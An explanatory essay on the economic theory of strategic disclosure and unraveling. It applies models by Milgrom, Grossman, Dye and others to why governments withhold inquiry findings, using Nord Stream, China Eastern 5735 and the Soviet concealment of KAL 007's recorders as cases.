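# Why governments withhold their own findings on disputed events: the theory of strategic disclosure

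## What a government decides when its inquiry is finished

Strategic disclosure is an informed party's choice about how much to reveal when it cares how others will react. Economists developed the theory mostly around markets. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) begins with a company showing audited accounts to investors and a salesman with a chart of furnace running costs, and asks what such sellers leave out and how sensible buyers respond. Governments face a similar choice after they investigate a disputed event, meaning one where governments, or factions within a country, publicly disagree about what caused it or who did it. Examples include the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan and the 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. An inquiry ends with a finding, which is the conclusion officials have reached and the evidence for it, whether or not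 anyone outside ever sees it. The government then has to decide what to do with that finding.

Sweden, Denmark and Germany each made that decision about the explosions that hit Nord Stream 1 and 2 on 26 September 2022. The pipelines were built to carry Russian gas to Germany under the Baltic Sea. The three countries opened separate inquiries and tightly controlled what information they released, according to Arab News' *Sweden ends Nord Stream sabotage probe, hands evidence to Germany* (2024).

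Sweden closed its Nord Stream investigation first, in February 2024. Its prosecutor, Mats Ljungqvist, said in the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *The prosecutor closes the Swedish investigation concerning gross sabotage against Nord Stream* (2024) that the authorities had "a clear view of the incident". He declined to give their conclusions or discuss suspects, and passed evidence to the Germans. Nineteen days later, Copenhagen Police (2024) closed the Danish case, concluding only that the sabotage was deliberate and naming nobody. Germany prosecuted a Ukrainian, Serhiy Kuznetsov, whose trial opened in Hamburg in October 2026. According to n-tv's *Nord Stream* (2026), he is accused of leading the bombing on behalf of Ukrainian state bodies.

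### The options

A government can publish everything, as is the default in civil aviation. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international air travel, calls for a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and a final report within 12 months. If the final report is late, the investigating state must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

The government can also publish a summary, or the full text with passages blacked out. The Danish statement is about as short as a summary can get. Cuts hide what the government wants to protect, but they also make the findings harder to believe. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, a study of how international organisations handle confidential material, point out that a claim stripped of its sensitive details may persuade nobody, because states have reasons to lie.

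Private sharing avoids some of that loss. Carnegie and Carson treat it as a third option besides silence and going public. They open with the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. After the tribunal set up procedures to protect confidential information, American leaders gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

A government can also delay publishing its findings. The US Army investigated the collision between one of its Black Hawk helicopters and an American Airlines regional jet near Washington, and dated its 50-page report 14 May 2026. The report became public only in October, after months of pressure from the passengers' families (Skores, 2026, *Army investigation into deadly midair collision made public after months of pressure*).

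A government may close the inquiry without a public conclusion, as Sweden did while sharing its evidence privately. Or it may keep the finding secret permanently, which outsiders can't distinguish from delay unless the finding is published. China has issued no final report on China Eastern flight 5735, which crashed in March 2022 and killed all 132 people on board, and outsiders can't tell whether the report is delayed, permanently withheld or unwritten. China's aviation regulator rejected a request for information, citing national security, according to AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*.

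### How an audience learns from silence

The theory reduces the decision to two parties. The sender holds the finding and chooses what to release. The audience acts on what it believes about the finding by voting, suing, retaliating or letting the matter drop. Its belief before the sender releases something or stays silent is its prior, and its belief afterward is its posterior. Bayes' rule describes how the audience updates from one to the other, and it is easiest to follow by counting cases.

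Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 air accidents, the finding would embarrass the government in charge of the inquiry. An outsider who knows only this would put the chance that any given finding is embarrassing at 20 per cent. Final reports are often missing. The *Annual Safety Report* from IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts completed investigations for only 63 per cent of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. At that rate, about 370 of the 1,000 reports would be missing. If governments withhold 160 of the 200 embarrassing findings, the other 210 missing reports must concern ordinary accidents. When a report is missing, the outsider's estimate that its finding is embarrassing therefore rises to 160 out of 370, or 43 per cent. That is more than double the original estimate, but the missing report is still slightly more likely to concern an ordinary accident.

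The 200 and the 160 are invented. The rate of missing reports is real and, if anything, low. Searle (2025), writing as IATA's safety director in *Timely Accident Reports Strengthen Aviation Safety*, put it at 43 per cent for accidents from 2018 to 2023. A year later, Searle gave Lampert (2026) a figure of about half, reported in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*. The posterior depends heavily on how often ordinary findings go missing. If a country's well-staffed agency fails to publish only 40 of the 800 ordinary reports, the same 160 withheld findings are among only 200 missing reports, and the posterior rises to 80 per cent.

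So far the example has assumed how governments behave. Game theory provides a way to check whether that behaviour makes sense for them, which is to see whether it is part of an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) defines an equilibrium by three conditions. The sender, here the government, chooses its best disclosure given how the audience will respond, the audience chooses its best response given what it believes, and those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

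The 1,000 accidents fail this test as they stand. Forty governments published an embarrassing finding, which raised suspicion to 100 per cent, when silence would have left it at 43. If they care only about suspicion, they should have kept quiet. Once they do, there are 410 silences, 200 of which conceal an embarrassing finding, and suspicion after a silence settles at 49 per cent. No government would then gain by changing its decision. One with an embarrassing finding prefers 49 per cent to the 100 that publishing would bring, and one with an ordinary finding and the staff to publish it prefers zero to 49. The 210 governments that never finished a report have no choice to make, but the result depends on them. Without them, the audience would know that every silent government had an embarrassing finding, which is the starting point of the unraveling argument.

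### What the audience can check

Hard evidence is evidence the audience can check, so the sender can hide it but cannot fake it. Ali and colleagues model this by letting the sender announce any set of possibilities that contains the truth. Suppose bad maintenance caused a plane crash, and the other possible causes were pilot error and a missile. The government may announce "maintenance" or "maintenance or pilot error", or it may leave all three causes open, but it cannot announce "a missile" because that leaves out the true cause.

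Cheap talk has no such limit, since the sender faces no penalty for a statement and nobody can check it, but it can still carry information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium the sender reports only a broad range that contains the truth, and that the audience can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that a sender can reveal everything if its interests match the audience's exactly, but that its statements convey nothing if their interests are exactly opposed.

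A simple example shows where the bands come from. Let a number between 0 and 1 stand for a foreign power's share of the blame for a sinking, with every value equally likely beforehand. The government wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Exact figures are useless because the public knows the government would keep adding 0.1. The government can instead use two vague statements, "largely our own doing" when the share is below 0.3 and "a foreign hand" when it is above. The public then assumes the middle of the band, 0.15 or 0.65. If the share is exactly 0.3, the government wants the public to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those figures, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. At any other share, the honest statement brings the public closer to the figure the government wants. If the government's bias grows to 0.25, the lower band shrinks to nothing and the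 public learns nothing from either statement.

Inquiry reports mix hard evidence with cheap talk. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, treats the two as ends of a continuum, since in practice people can usually misreport, but with some downside to themselves. Kartik notes that firms file earnings figures that take effort to manipulate and add explanations that take none. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, shows that any equilibrium of a disclosure game can be expressed as a combination of cheap-talk equilibria. Roughly, the evidence narrows the possibilities, and the sender uses cheap talk to communicate about those that remain.

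The recordings in a crash report are easier to verify than the judgements drawn from them. Data from flight 5735 show that the fuel switches for both engines went off at the same time before the plane fell. Regan, reporting for CNN, explains that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released those data in response to a freedom of information request. Because the Americans had a copy, Beijing could decline to discuss the recording but could not credibly invent a different one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026) presents the same data as pointing to a deliberate act. That may well be right, but readers who can verify the switch positions still have to rely on someone else's judgement about who moved the switches and why.

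### Several audiences at once

Everyone can read a published report, but its readers want different things. Searle writes that among those awaiting news of the 2025 Air India crash, families want to know what happened to their relatives, aviation professionals want lessons, and the public wants reassurance. A dispute between states involves more groups. Legislators may use a finding against the ministers who release it, and allies may have supplied part of the evidence on condition of secrecy. An adversary will study the text for signs of how the government found out, and a criminal court needs evidence that the defence can challenge.

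These conflicts make silence weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose a government would gain 4 units of goodwill at home by publishing a finding but lose 6 with an ally. It stays silent even though the finding would make it look good to its own voters, and voters who take the silence as an admission are wrong. Private sharing appeals to governments in this position because they can choose who sees the finding. A Swedish prosecutor could give German investigators material for a trial without telling the Swedish public whom it implicated.

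### Who "the state" is

So far we have treated the sender as one actor with one set of aims. This simplifies the analysis, but it is sometimes a bad assumption. In the case of the Washington collision, it isn't useful to ask what "the United States" wanted to reveal, because different agencies handled disclosure differently. The NTSB, a civilian agency, held investigative hearings in August 2025, which Searle praised as a timely update. The Army's report stayed out of public view for nearly five months after the date on its cover.

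Germany is even harder to treat as a single decision-maker. Its government has backed Ukraine throughout the war, while its federal prosecutors have put a Ukrainian on trial for an attack they attribute to Ukrainian state bodies. Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026) describes the trial as a possible test of that support. A government that weighed every disclosure against its partnership with Ukraine would probably not have chosen to make this one. The trial is easier to explain if prosecutors followed the evidence to an indictment regardless of what ministers preferred.

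Governments also fail to publish for innocent reasons, the most common of which is probably a lack of qualified staff. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told Lampert that this is the usual reason given for a missing accident report, though some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect that somebody brought the plane down on purpose. Searle hears the same explanation and adds that states never cite politics, though an observer can sometimes infer it. The explanation is cheap talk, since a government with something to hide would say the same. The pattern of missing reports is better evidence. Searle's count of them includes only 12 fatal accidents, out of what must be dozens in all, so most of the missing reports concern accidents in which nobody died and a government usually has less to conceal.

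Procedure also takes time. Before India approves its final report on the Air India crash, which killed 260 people, it should send a draft to the other countries involved for comment. Some inquiries also fail to settle the question, leaving officials with a lot of evidence but no conclusion they would endorse.

Inertia, legal process and an inconclusive result can all look like strategy, so a strategic explanation is worth accepting only if it predicts something they do not. For example, understaffing should leave gaps across an agency's whole caseload, whereas an agency that is concealing findings should publish as normal except in the cases that would be damaging.

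Sweden's silence on the Nord Stream sabotage cannot be shown to be strategic. The Swedish Security Service's *Investigation into gross sabotage has been closed* (2024) says the inquiry existed to establish whether the attack targeted Sweden and threatened its security. Once the inquiry found that it did not, the prosecutor concluded that Swedish courts lacked jurisdiction, and the secrecy of legal cooperation with Germany ruled out further comment. A government determined to bury a finding would not give the evidence to foreign prosecutors who might present it in open court. Sweden may still have preferred to let Germany name the culprit, which would also explain the silence, but nothing on the record favours that explanation over the legal one.

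The evidence of concealment is stronger for flight 5735. A shortage of investigators could delay a final report, but it would not explain why the regulator refused to release information on grounds of national security. The American release rules out an unreadable recorder as the explanation. However, Chinese investigators may never have agreed on who moved the switches, and that disagreement could also have delayed the final report for four years.

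## Why silence should give the finding away

In the example of 1,000 accidents, silence would protect nobody without the 210 unfinished reports. Economists call this reasoning "unraveling." Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for sellers who know more about a product than buyers do.

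### Five findings

An inquiry into a ship's sinking grades the government's conduct from 1 (damning) to 5 (exonerating). The public thinks each grade is equally likely. The government wants the public's estimate of the grade to be as high as possible. It can publish the finding or say nothing, but it can't forge one.

If governments in this position always stayed silent, silence would carry no information and the public would expect the average grade, 3. A government holding a 4 or a 5 has a better finding than the public expects, so it publishes. The public can work this out and concludes that a silent government holds a 1, a 2 or a 3, which average 2. Now the government with a 3 is better off publishing. That leaves the 1 and the 2, which average 1.5, so the government with a 2 publishes as well. The public then infers that a silent government holds a 1, so the government with the damning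 finding gains nothing by hiding it.

These steps are a chain of reasoning, so a public that can follow them reaches the conclusion immediately. A good reputation makes a damning finding less likely, but it doesn't make silence any safer. If the public is 90 per cent sure that the finding is a 5 and divides the other 10 per cent evenly among the four lower grades, its estimate after silence starts at 4.75, and only a government with a 5 publishes. Silence then rules out a 5, and the estimate falls to 2.5, the average of the remaining grades. Governments with a 3 or a 4 therefore publish, then those with a 2, and the public again takes silence to mean a 1.

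A finer scale adds steps but doesn't change the result. Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, uses the example of a firm whose value lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The market's estimate after silence falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and on toward zero. Jiang also gives a shorter argument. If the estimate after silence is *s*, everyone with a finding better than *s* publishes, so everyone who stays silent has *s* or less. If *s* were above the bottom of the scale, the senders with the worst findings would be among the silent and would pull the average below *s*. The estimate can therefore be correct only if *s* is at the bottom of the scale.

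Milgrom's proof also covers governments that publish part of what they know. A government can always publish everything, so it will publish less only if that leaves the public's estimate at least as high as the truth. A public that follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so it cannot overestimate some findings without underestimating others. Since no government would accept an underestimate, the estimate must equal the truth for every finding.

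How strongly the government cares about the public's opinion makes no difference, as long as it prefers a higher estimate to a lower one. The public also doesn't need experience of the government's earlier inquiries, which matters because disputed events are often the only ones of their kind. Grossman assumes a seller who has never dealt with the buyer before and never will again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people.

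If the public ignored every report and the government never published anything useful, neither could gain by changing course alone, so this too would be an equilibrium under a loose definition. Milgrom rejects it because the public would have to disregard a precise, checkable report that bears on its own decision. He uses a stricter definition, sequential equilibrium, which requires the public to respond sensibly to any report, including one it does not expect. Full disclosure is the only outcome that meets this definition.

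### Statements that are true but vague

Governments often publish something between everything and nothing. Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who can't lie about the number but can be vague. If the label says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

The same reasoning applies when a government names several possible grades. If it says its grade is 2, 4 or 5, the public can rule out 5, since a government with a 5 would have said so. The public can then rule out 4 for the same reason, which leaves 2. Similarly, if deliberate wrongdoing is grade 1 and an official summary rules out only that, the public should take the summary to mean 2.

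Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". The audience is sceptical about whatever the government leaves out, and the government, knowing this, leaves out nothing that would help it. Milgrom returned to the subject with John Roberts in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* (Mathis, 2008) groups that paper with the two from 1981 because in all three the sender can prove exactly what it knows and always wants to push the audience's belief in the same direction.

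Sometimes a sender leaves things out because the audience has limited patience. Milgrom analyses a case where the buyer can absorb only some of the data. If an inquiry ran ten independent tests and the public will read only three results, then in Milgrom's equilibrium the government publishes the three most favourable. The public assumes that the other seven are no better than the weakest of those three, which is milder than assuming the worst. But if the government publishes only two results when it had room for three, the public assumes the worst about all eight that are missing. An executive summary can therefore be short without arousing much suspicion, provided the audience accepts that there was no room for more.

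### The conditions

The argument depends on five conditions, and governments investigating disputed events often fail to meet at least one of them.

Silence can give a finding away only if the audience knows that the finding exists. Otherwise a government with a bad finding looks the same as one with none. The audience's reaction to a partial disclosure also depends on how much it thinks the government knows. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that in the equilibrium best for the audience, a sender does worse when the audience expects it to hold more evidence, whatever evidence it really holds. Rappoport cites the "CSI effect", in which jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they wonder what the prosecutor left out. By the same logic, a navy famous for its underwater sensors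 should get less benefit of the doubt about a sinking than a navy without any.

Outsiders also need to be able to check the evidence. If they can't, every government will claim a 5, nobody will believe it, and the public's estimate will stay at 3. If outsiders can verify an exonerating finding but none of the lower grades, the argument stops after its first step. The government with a 5 publishes, and the public's estimate for the other four is 2.5. Those with a 3 or a 4 would like to correct that estimate but can't.

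However, a government doesn't have to prove its exact grade. Mathis shows that proving a minimum is enough when the sender always wants a higher estimate. If a government with a 3 proves that its finding is no worse than 3, a sceptical audience will assume it is exactly 3. The audience may learn the finding even if the government has some room to misreport. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who investigates out of sight and can misreport only within limits. In equilibrium the audience is as sceptical as possible of the sender's claims, and it still learns everything the sender discovered.

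Milgrom points out that his buyer must also be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which is more demanding than verifying the facts in the report. This requirement is hard for official inquiries to meet. Outsiders may be able to authenticate every photograph in a report on a sinking, but they can't easily tell whether the investigators took others.

The theorem requires publishing to be free or nearly free, and Grossman warns that it fails when disclosure is costly. In the five-grade example, the argument stops one step early if publishing brings a loss worth more than half a grade. At that step, observers take silence to mean an average grade of 1.5, and a government with a 2 would end up with less than that if it published. Governments face such a loss whenever a finding would expose a secret source.

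The fourth condition is that the government ranks the audience's possible beliefs in the same order whatever it has found, and that the audience knows this order. Let 1 now stand for an accident caused by the ship's own crew and 5 for an enemy attack. Some governments want the world to believe it was an attack, because that belief brings allies to their side. Others want to avoid a war and would prefer the world to believe it was an accident. Outsiders can't tell which kind of government they are dealing with and think the two equally likely.

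If outsiders estimate 3 after a silence, a government that wants support publishes a 4 or a 5 and hides a 1 or a 2. A government that wants to avoid war does the reverse. The hidden findings are then 1, 2, 4 and 5, which average 3, so the outsiders' estimate is correct and neither government gains by changing what it publishes. (A government with a 3 doesn't care either way.) Outsiders can no longer tell from silence whether the finding was high or low. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* examines a related doubt, whether the sender is honest or has an agenda. Her example is a financial adviser who may earn a commission on the fund he recommends.

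Finally, the audience has to follow the reasoning through every step. If the public reads nothing into silence, its estimate stays at 3, and governments with a finding of 1 or 2 benefit from withholding it. If the public takes only the first step, its estimate falls to 2, and a government with a 1 still benefits. Experiments can test how many steps real people take. The audience can also reason less when several informed parties have conflicting interests. Mathis describes a result by Lipman and Seppi in which such an audience simply believes any claim that no rival refutes. This might apply when two hostile governments have copies of the same flight recorder data.

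### Finding the worst reading

To read a statement sceptically, the audience must know which finding would be worst for the government. This is easy in the five-grade example, where every government wants a higher estimate, so the worst reading is the lowest grade that the statement allows. Later researchers have studied how widely the idea applies.

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, extended this result to several parties who make certifiable statements before playing a game against one another. States that publish evidence in a crisis and then decide whether to escalate are in roughly that situation. As Mathis summarises the result, all private information is revealed if each party can prove a lower bound on its own information and benefits when the others raise their estimate of that information.

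Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, let the sender's preferred response depend on what the sender knows. In Mathis's medical example, a doctor examines a patient, who then decides how much surgery to authorise. Both want more surgery when the condition is worse, but the doctor wants less than the patient would choose in mild cases and more in severe ones. If the doctor withholds the diagnosis, the patient should assume the borderline condition at which the two would agree. The patient would then authorise more surgery than the doctor wants in a mild case and less in a severe one, so the doctor discloses in both.

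A government that exaggerates in both directions is in the same position as the doctor. If its finding is 2, it wants the public to believe the event was purely an accident, and if its finding is 4, purely an attack. If the public takes silence to mean 3, the government has a reason to publish either finding, because each is closer than 3 to what it wants the public to believe. The worst interpretation of silence for the government is therefore in the middle of the scale, where most people would not expect it.

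*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a general test for identifying a worst reading. An arrow runs from one finding to another whenever a government holding the first would rather have the audience believe the second. A finding is a worst reading if no arrow points to it, because no government with a different finding would stay silent in the hope that people would assume that one. With the original five grades, every arrow points to a higher grade, so the worst reading is 1.

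If the arrows form a loop, every finding in the loop has an arrow pointing to it, so the audience has no worst finding to assume. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that, when the audience attributes any evasion to a single finding, full disclosure is an equilibrium only if every set of findings that a sender can prove contains a worst one, and each sender can prove, with a message of its own, a set in which its true finding is the worst. Mathis had found similar conditions for one sender and one audience.

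### When no reading is the worst

Loops can easily arise with governments. Suppose a ship sinks, either through the navy's own negligence or because a stronger neighbour attacked it. If the navy was negligent, ministers would be embarrassed and would much rather blame the neighbour. But if the neighbour did attack, voters would demand retaliation that the government can't risk, so ministers would rather take the blame for negligence. The government's payoffs below are invented.

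| True finding | Public believes negligence | Public believes attack |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0 | 2 |
| Attack | −1 | −3 |

If the public reads silence as negligence, a government that suffered an attack will stay silent, since it gets −1 that way and −3 by publishing. If the public reads silence as an attack, the negligent government stays silent and gets 2 instead of 0. If the public thinks the two are equally likely, silence is worth 1 to the negligent government and −2 to the one that suffered an attack, so both prefer it to publishing. The same holds at any odds short of certainty. In the only equilibrium, neither government publishes, and the public believes what it believed before the inquiry.

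All the other conditions hold in this example. The public knows that a finding exists and could check it, publishing affects the government only through the public's reaction, and everyone reasons perfectly. The public even knows what the government would want in each case. Unraveling fails only because the government's preferred belief changes with its finding.

A loop can also run through three culprits. If its own crew was at fault, a government may prefer to blame an ally. If the ally was at fault, the government may prefer to blame an adversary to protect the alliance. If the adversary was at fault, the government may prefer to blame its crew to avoid a war. Assume that in each case this is the only false belief the government would prefer to the truth. Complete silence then has no worst reading, but a partial statement can have one. If the government says only that its crew was not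 to blame, the public should suspect the ally, because a government with evidence against the adversary would not want the ally blamed.

The public can sometimes escape the loop of three by dividing its suspicion among the culprits. Suppose each government would gain 1 if the public held the false belief it prefers and lose 5 if the public held the other false belief. If the public suspected all three culprits equally, a silent government would lose 4/3 on average, so it would do better to publish. Dividing suspicion doesn't work in the example with two causes, because the only false belief there is one the government likes.

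A government may also want different audiences to believe different things. It may want its voters to blame a foreign attack, which excuses the navy, and its trading partners to blame an accident, which keeps ships coming. The worst outcome for the government is then that voters infer an accident and trading partners infer an attack. But both groups see the same silence, and in the equilibrium that Hagenbach and colleagues use, all observers have to draw the same conclusion from an unexpected evasion. The two groups therefore cannot each assume what is worst for the government.

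This doesn't always let the government hide its finding. If outsiders know that it cares more about voters than trade, they know it would rather people believed there was an attack, so they can take silence as a sign of an accident. They can't make that inference if the balance depends on the finding. Voters may matter more after an accident, because they would punish ministers for it, and trading partners may matter more after an attack, because a war would stop shipping. The government then prefers the false belief in both cases, which is the same problem as in the table.

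Denmark's failure to name a culprit for the Nord Stream explosions is hard to interpret. A reader who applied Grossman's rule would look for the culprit Denmark least wanted to name. Naming Russia would have raised the question of how to respond to an attack near the Danish coast, and naming Ukraine would have embarrassed a country Denmark supports. Outsiders can't say with any confidence which Denmark would have liked less, so even if the police had a suspect, their silence is poor evidence about who it was.

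## When outsiders cannot tell whether a finding exists

After many disputed events, outsiders don't know whether the government has a finding, so unraveling can't be complete. The government may have no finding because, for example, a wreck lies too deep for divers or an inquiry ended without an answer. A government that has learned nothing can't prove it, because it would have to show that none of its files contain evidence.

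Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) works out how much this doubt protects a sender with a bad finding, and Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) extends the analysis. Both papers are about company managers, but the argument applies to governments with little change.

### The threshold

Let *x* stand for the finding, with higher numbers better for the government. Outsiders think the government has a finding with probability *p*. If it has one, it can publish it truthfully or stay silent, and if it has none, it can only stay silent. Let *t* be the outsiders' estimate of *x* after a silence. The government publishes any finding above *t* and hides any finding below it, so *t* is the disclosure threshold, where the government is indifferent between publishing and silence.

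Two groups of governments are then silent. Those without a finding are a fraction 1 − *p* of all cases, and the best guess about them is the average finding, *m*. Those hiding a finding are a fraction *p* × *F*(*t*), where *F*(*t*) is the share of findings at or below *t*. The estimate after silence has to be the average over both groups. Jiang (2023), in *BA 932 Session 5 Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding*, rearranges this requirement into a single equation:

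(1 − *p*)(*m* − *t*) = *p* × (the integral of *F* from the lowest finding up to *t*)

The left side measures how far the governments with no finding pull the estimate above *t*. The integral on the right adds up how far the hidden findings fall short of *t*, so that side measures how far they pull the estimate down. Raising *t* weakens the upward pull and strengthens the downward pull, so the two are equal at exactly one value of *t*, between the worst finding and the average.

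If every finding between 0 and 1 is equally likely, *m* is 1/2 and the integral is *t*²/2. The equation becomes (1 − *p*)(1/2 − *t*) = *pt*²/2. Its solution is *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*.

| Chance that a finding exists (*p*) | Threshold (*t*) | Share of silences that hide a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Silence protects a government less as *p* rises, because fewer of the silent governments have no finding. The estimate that outsiders form after silence therefore falls, so governments with middling findings start to publish, and their departure lowers the estimate again. This is unraveling, but it stops before the governments with the worst findings publish. Even when only one government in a hundred has no finding, those with the worst 9 per cent of findings can still hide.

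This protection harms governments that really know nothing. At *p* = 0.5, outsiders rate them at 0.41, although the right estimate for them is 0.5. A government hiding a finding of 0.1 also gets 0.41. The outsiders' estimate is right on average, but it is too low for governments that know nothing and much too high for the one hiding its finding.

Concealment is most common when *p* is 0.75, at which point one government in four hides a finding. At lower values of *p*, fewer governments have anything to hide, and at higher values, fewer stay silent because silence makes outsiders too suspicious.

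When the public is unsure whether a finding exists, a trusted government can conceal more than a distrusted one. A good reputation is no help when everyone knows that a finding exists. Suppose there is an even chance that the inquiry into the sinking produced a grade. If all five grades are equally likely, the public's estimate after silence is 2.57, so governments hide a 1 or a 2. If the public is 90 per cent sure that any finding would be a 5, its estimate after silence is 4.55, so a government can hide even a 4.

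### Incomplete findings and the burden of proof

In Dye's model, a government knows everything or nothing. Real inquiries often establish part of the answer, and outsiders may not know which part. Jiang's slides cover a 1994 model by Hyun Song Shin in which the sender learns some facts and misses others. In equilibrium, the sender publishes all its good news and suppresses the bad, which Shin calls a "sanitization strategy".

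Suppose a government announces that its conduct deserves "at least a 3" out of 5. Its investigators had a 1/2 chance of learning whether it deserved at least a 4, and a separate 1/2 chance of learning whether it deserved a 5. A trusting reader treats 3, 4 and 5 as equally likely and estimates 4. A more careful reader notices that a government with a true grade of 4 would say only "at least 3" if its investigators had missed the evidence for a 4, which happens half the time. If the true grade were 5, they must have missed both pieces of evidence, which happens a quarter of the time. Weighting the grades by these chances gives an estimate of 3.57. A reader who was certain that the government knew everything would estimate 3.

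In another 1994 paper, *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin considered two informed parties with opposite interests. Suppose a ship has sunk, and outsiders think an attack and an accident equally likely. The ship's government wants them to believe it was an attack, and if it was, the government has a 90 per cent chance of being able to prove it. If it was an accident, the accused neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of being able to prove that. Each hides evidence that helps the other. If neither produces anything, the chance of an attack falls from 50 per cent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17 per cent. Silence on both sides counts against the party that was more likely to have evidence, so Shin would place the heavier burden of proof on the better-informed side.

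### How officials keep the doubt alive

A government that wants to stay silent benefits when outsiders' estimate of *p* falls. The mildest way to lower it is to say the matter is still under investigation, as the Pentagon has done about the school strike in Minab. Officials can say this about almost any event, and it is often true.

Denying that evidence exists is a stronger defense than refusing to release it. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the US Justice Department told a court that the Air Force had reused a radar tape that might have shown the plane going astray, not knowing that anyone would need it. Sayle (1993), in *Closing the File on Flight 007*, considers tampering "not proved". Air forces do reuse tapes, so outsiders can't tell whether an erasure was routine or meant to hide evidence.

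Splitting an inquiry makes a complete answer less likely. Suppose a single inquiry has a 70 per cent chance of establishing who was responsible. If two agencies instead each have a 70 per cent chance of resolving half the question, and the answer requires both halves, *p* falls to 49 per cent and the threshold in the uniform example rises from 0.35 to 0.42. Inquiries can be split for jurisdictional as well as strategic reasons, as when Sweden, Denmark and Germany each investigated Nord Stream.

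Ministers may also limit what an inquiry can find. Flinders (2024), in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries*, notes that the traditional complaint about British inquiries was that ministers controlled the terms of reference, the chair and the resources. The most thorough method is never to commission an inquiry, so that ministers can truthfully claim ignorance.

### The recorders of Korean Air Lines flight 007

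A Korean airliner left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 with 269 people on board. It was off course for more than five hours and crossed Soviet territory before a Soviet fighter hit it near the island of Sakhalin, killing everyone on board. President Reagan accused the Soviets of knowingly destroying a civilian airliner, while Moscow blamed an American spying operation. Much of the evidence about what the crew had been doing was on the seabed, in the plane's cockpit voice and flight data recorders.

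The Soviet leadership took its public position before it had the flight recorders. Minutes of a meeting on 8 September (*CPSU CC Politburo Session, Korean Air Flight 007*, Wilson Center, 1983) record the KGB chief, Viktor Chebrikov, warning colleagues that the water was 400 to 600 metres deep and difficult to work in. The next day Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the general staff, told a press conference that the intrusion was a proven intelligence operation.

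The wreck turned out to be at a depth of 174 metres. About a month after the crash, civilian divers began working from a drilling ship, mainly to find the recorders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, interviewed two of the divers and their supervisor in 1993. It reported that the divers recovered the data recorder after about a week and the voice recorder three days later.

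Moscow kept this to itself, and ICAO's first report on the shootdown, in December 1983, included a Soviet statement that searchers had not found the recorders. When ICAO's secretary general visited the Soviet Union a month earlier, his hosts told him they could not finish their inquiry because other governments were withholding information. On 30 November the Soviet foreign ministry sent Washington nine pages of questions about the plane, its crew and its flight. Both episodes appear in the Wilson Center's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a review of the archives by V. A. Martynov, an adviser at the Russian foreign ministry.

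By then Soviet experts had examined the tapes. Sayle quotes their report to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, dated 18 November 1983, the day after the secretary general's visit ended. The experts found no "outright proof that the flight was performing an intelligence mission". They advised against giving the recorders to ICAO and recommended keeping "these recorders' presence in the U.S.S.R. a secret".

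Chebrikov and the defence minister, Dmitriy Ustinov, explained the reasoning in another memorandum to Andropov. They expected each side to use the data to support its own account, and they feared "a new phase in anti-Soviet hysteria". As far as they knew, neither the United States nor Japan had any information about the recorders, and Soviet ships were still pretending to search to mislead both countries. A further memorandum warned that the recordings could help confirm that the fighter had neither tried to radio the airliner on the emergency frequency nor fired tracer rounds as a warning, although TASS, the state news agency, had already said publicly that it had fired them.

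These officials reasoned much as Dye's model assumes. They compared publication with silence and checked whether outsiders knew the evidence existed. The sham search was an attempt to keep *p* low, and it took more effort than a bare denial. For this to make sense, the tapes only had to be worse for Moscow than what people already believed.

Prevailing beliefs about the disaster suited Moscow fairly well. Sayle reports that in a mid-September 1983 poll, three out of five Americans thought their own government was withholding vital information about it. In March 1984 the president of ICAO's Council told the head of the Soviet delegation that the Soviets had persuaded many representatives of developing countries that their account had some foundation. He added that ICAO could consider the matter closed unless new information appeared. Sayle says the spy-flight theories lasted so long partly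 because nobody in the West suspected that Moscow had the recorders.

The Soviet government disclosed more when outsiders had evidence of their own. At first it said only that an intruder had flown on toward the Sea of Japan. On 6 September, the day the United States played intercepted Soviet radio traffic at the UN Security Council, it admitted that a fighter had carried out an order to "halt the flight". This fits a prediction Jiang draws from the model, that bad news from other sources makes a sender more likely to release its own.

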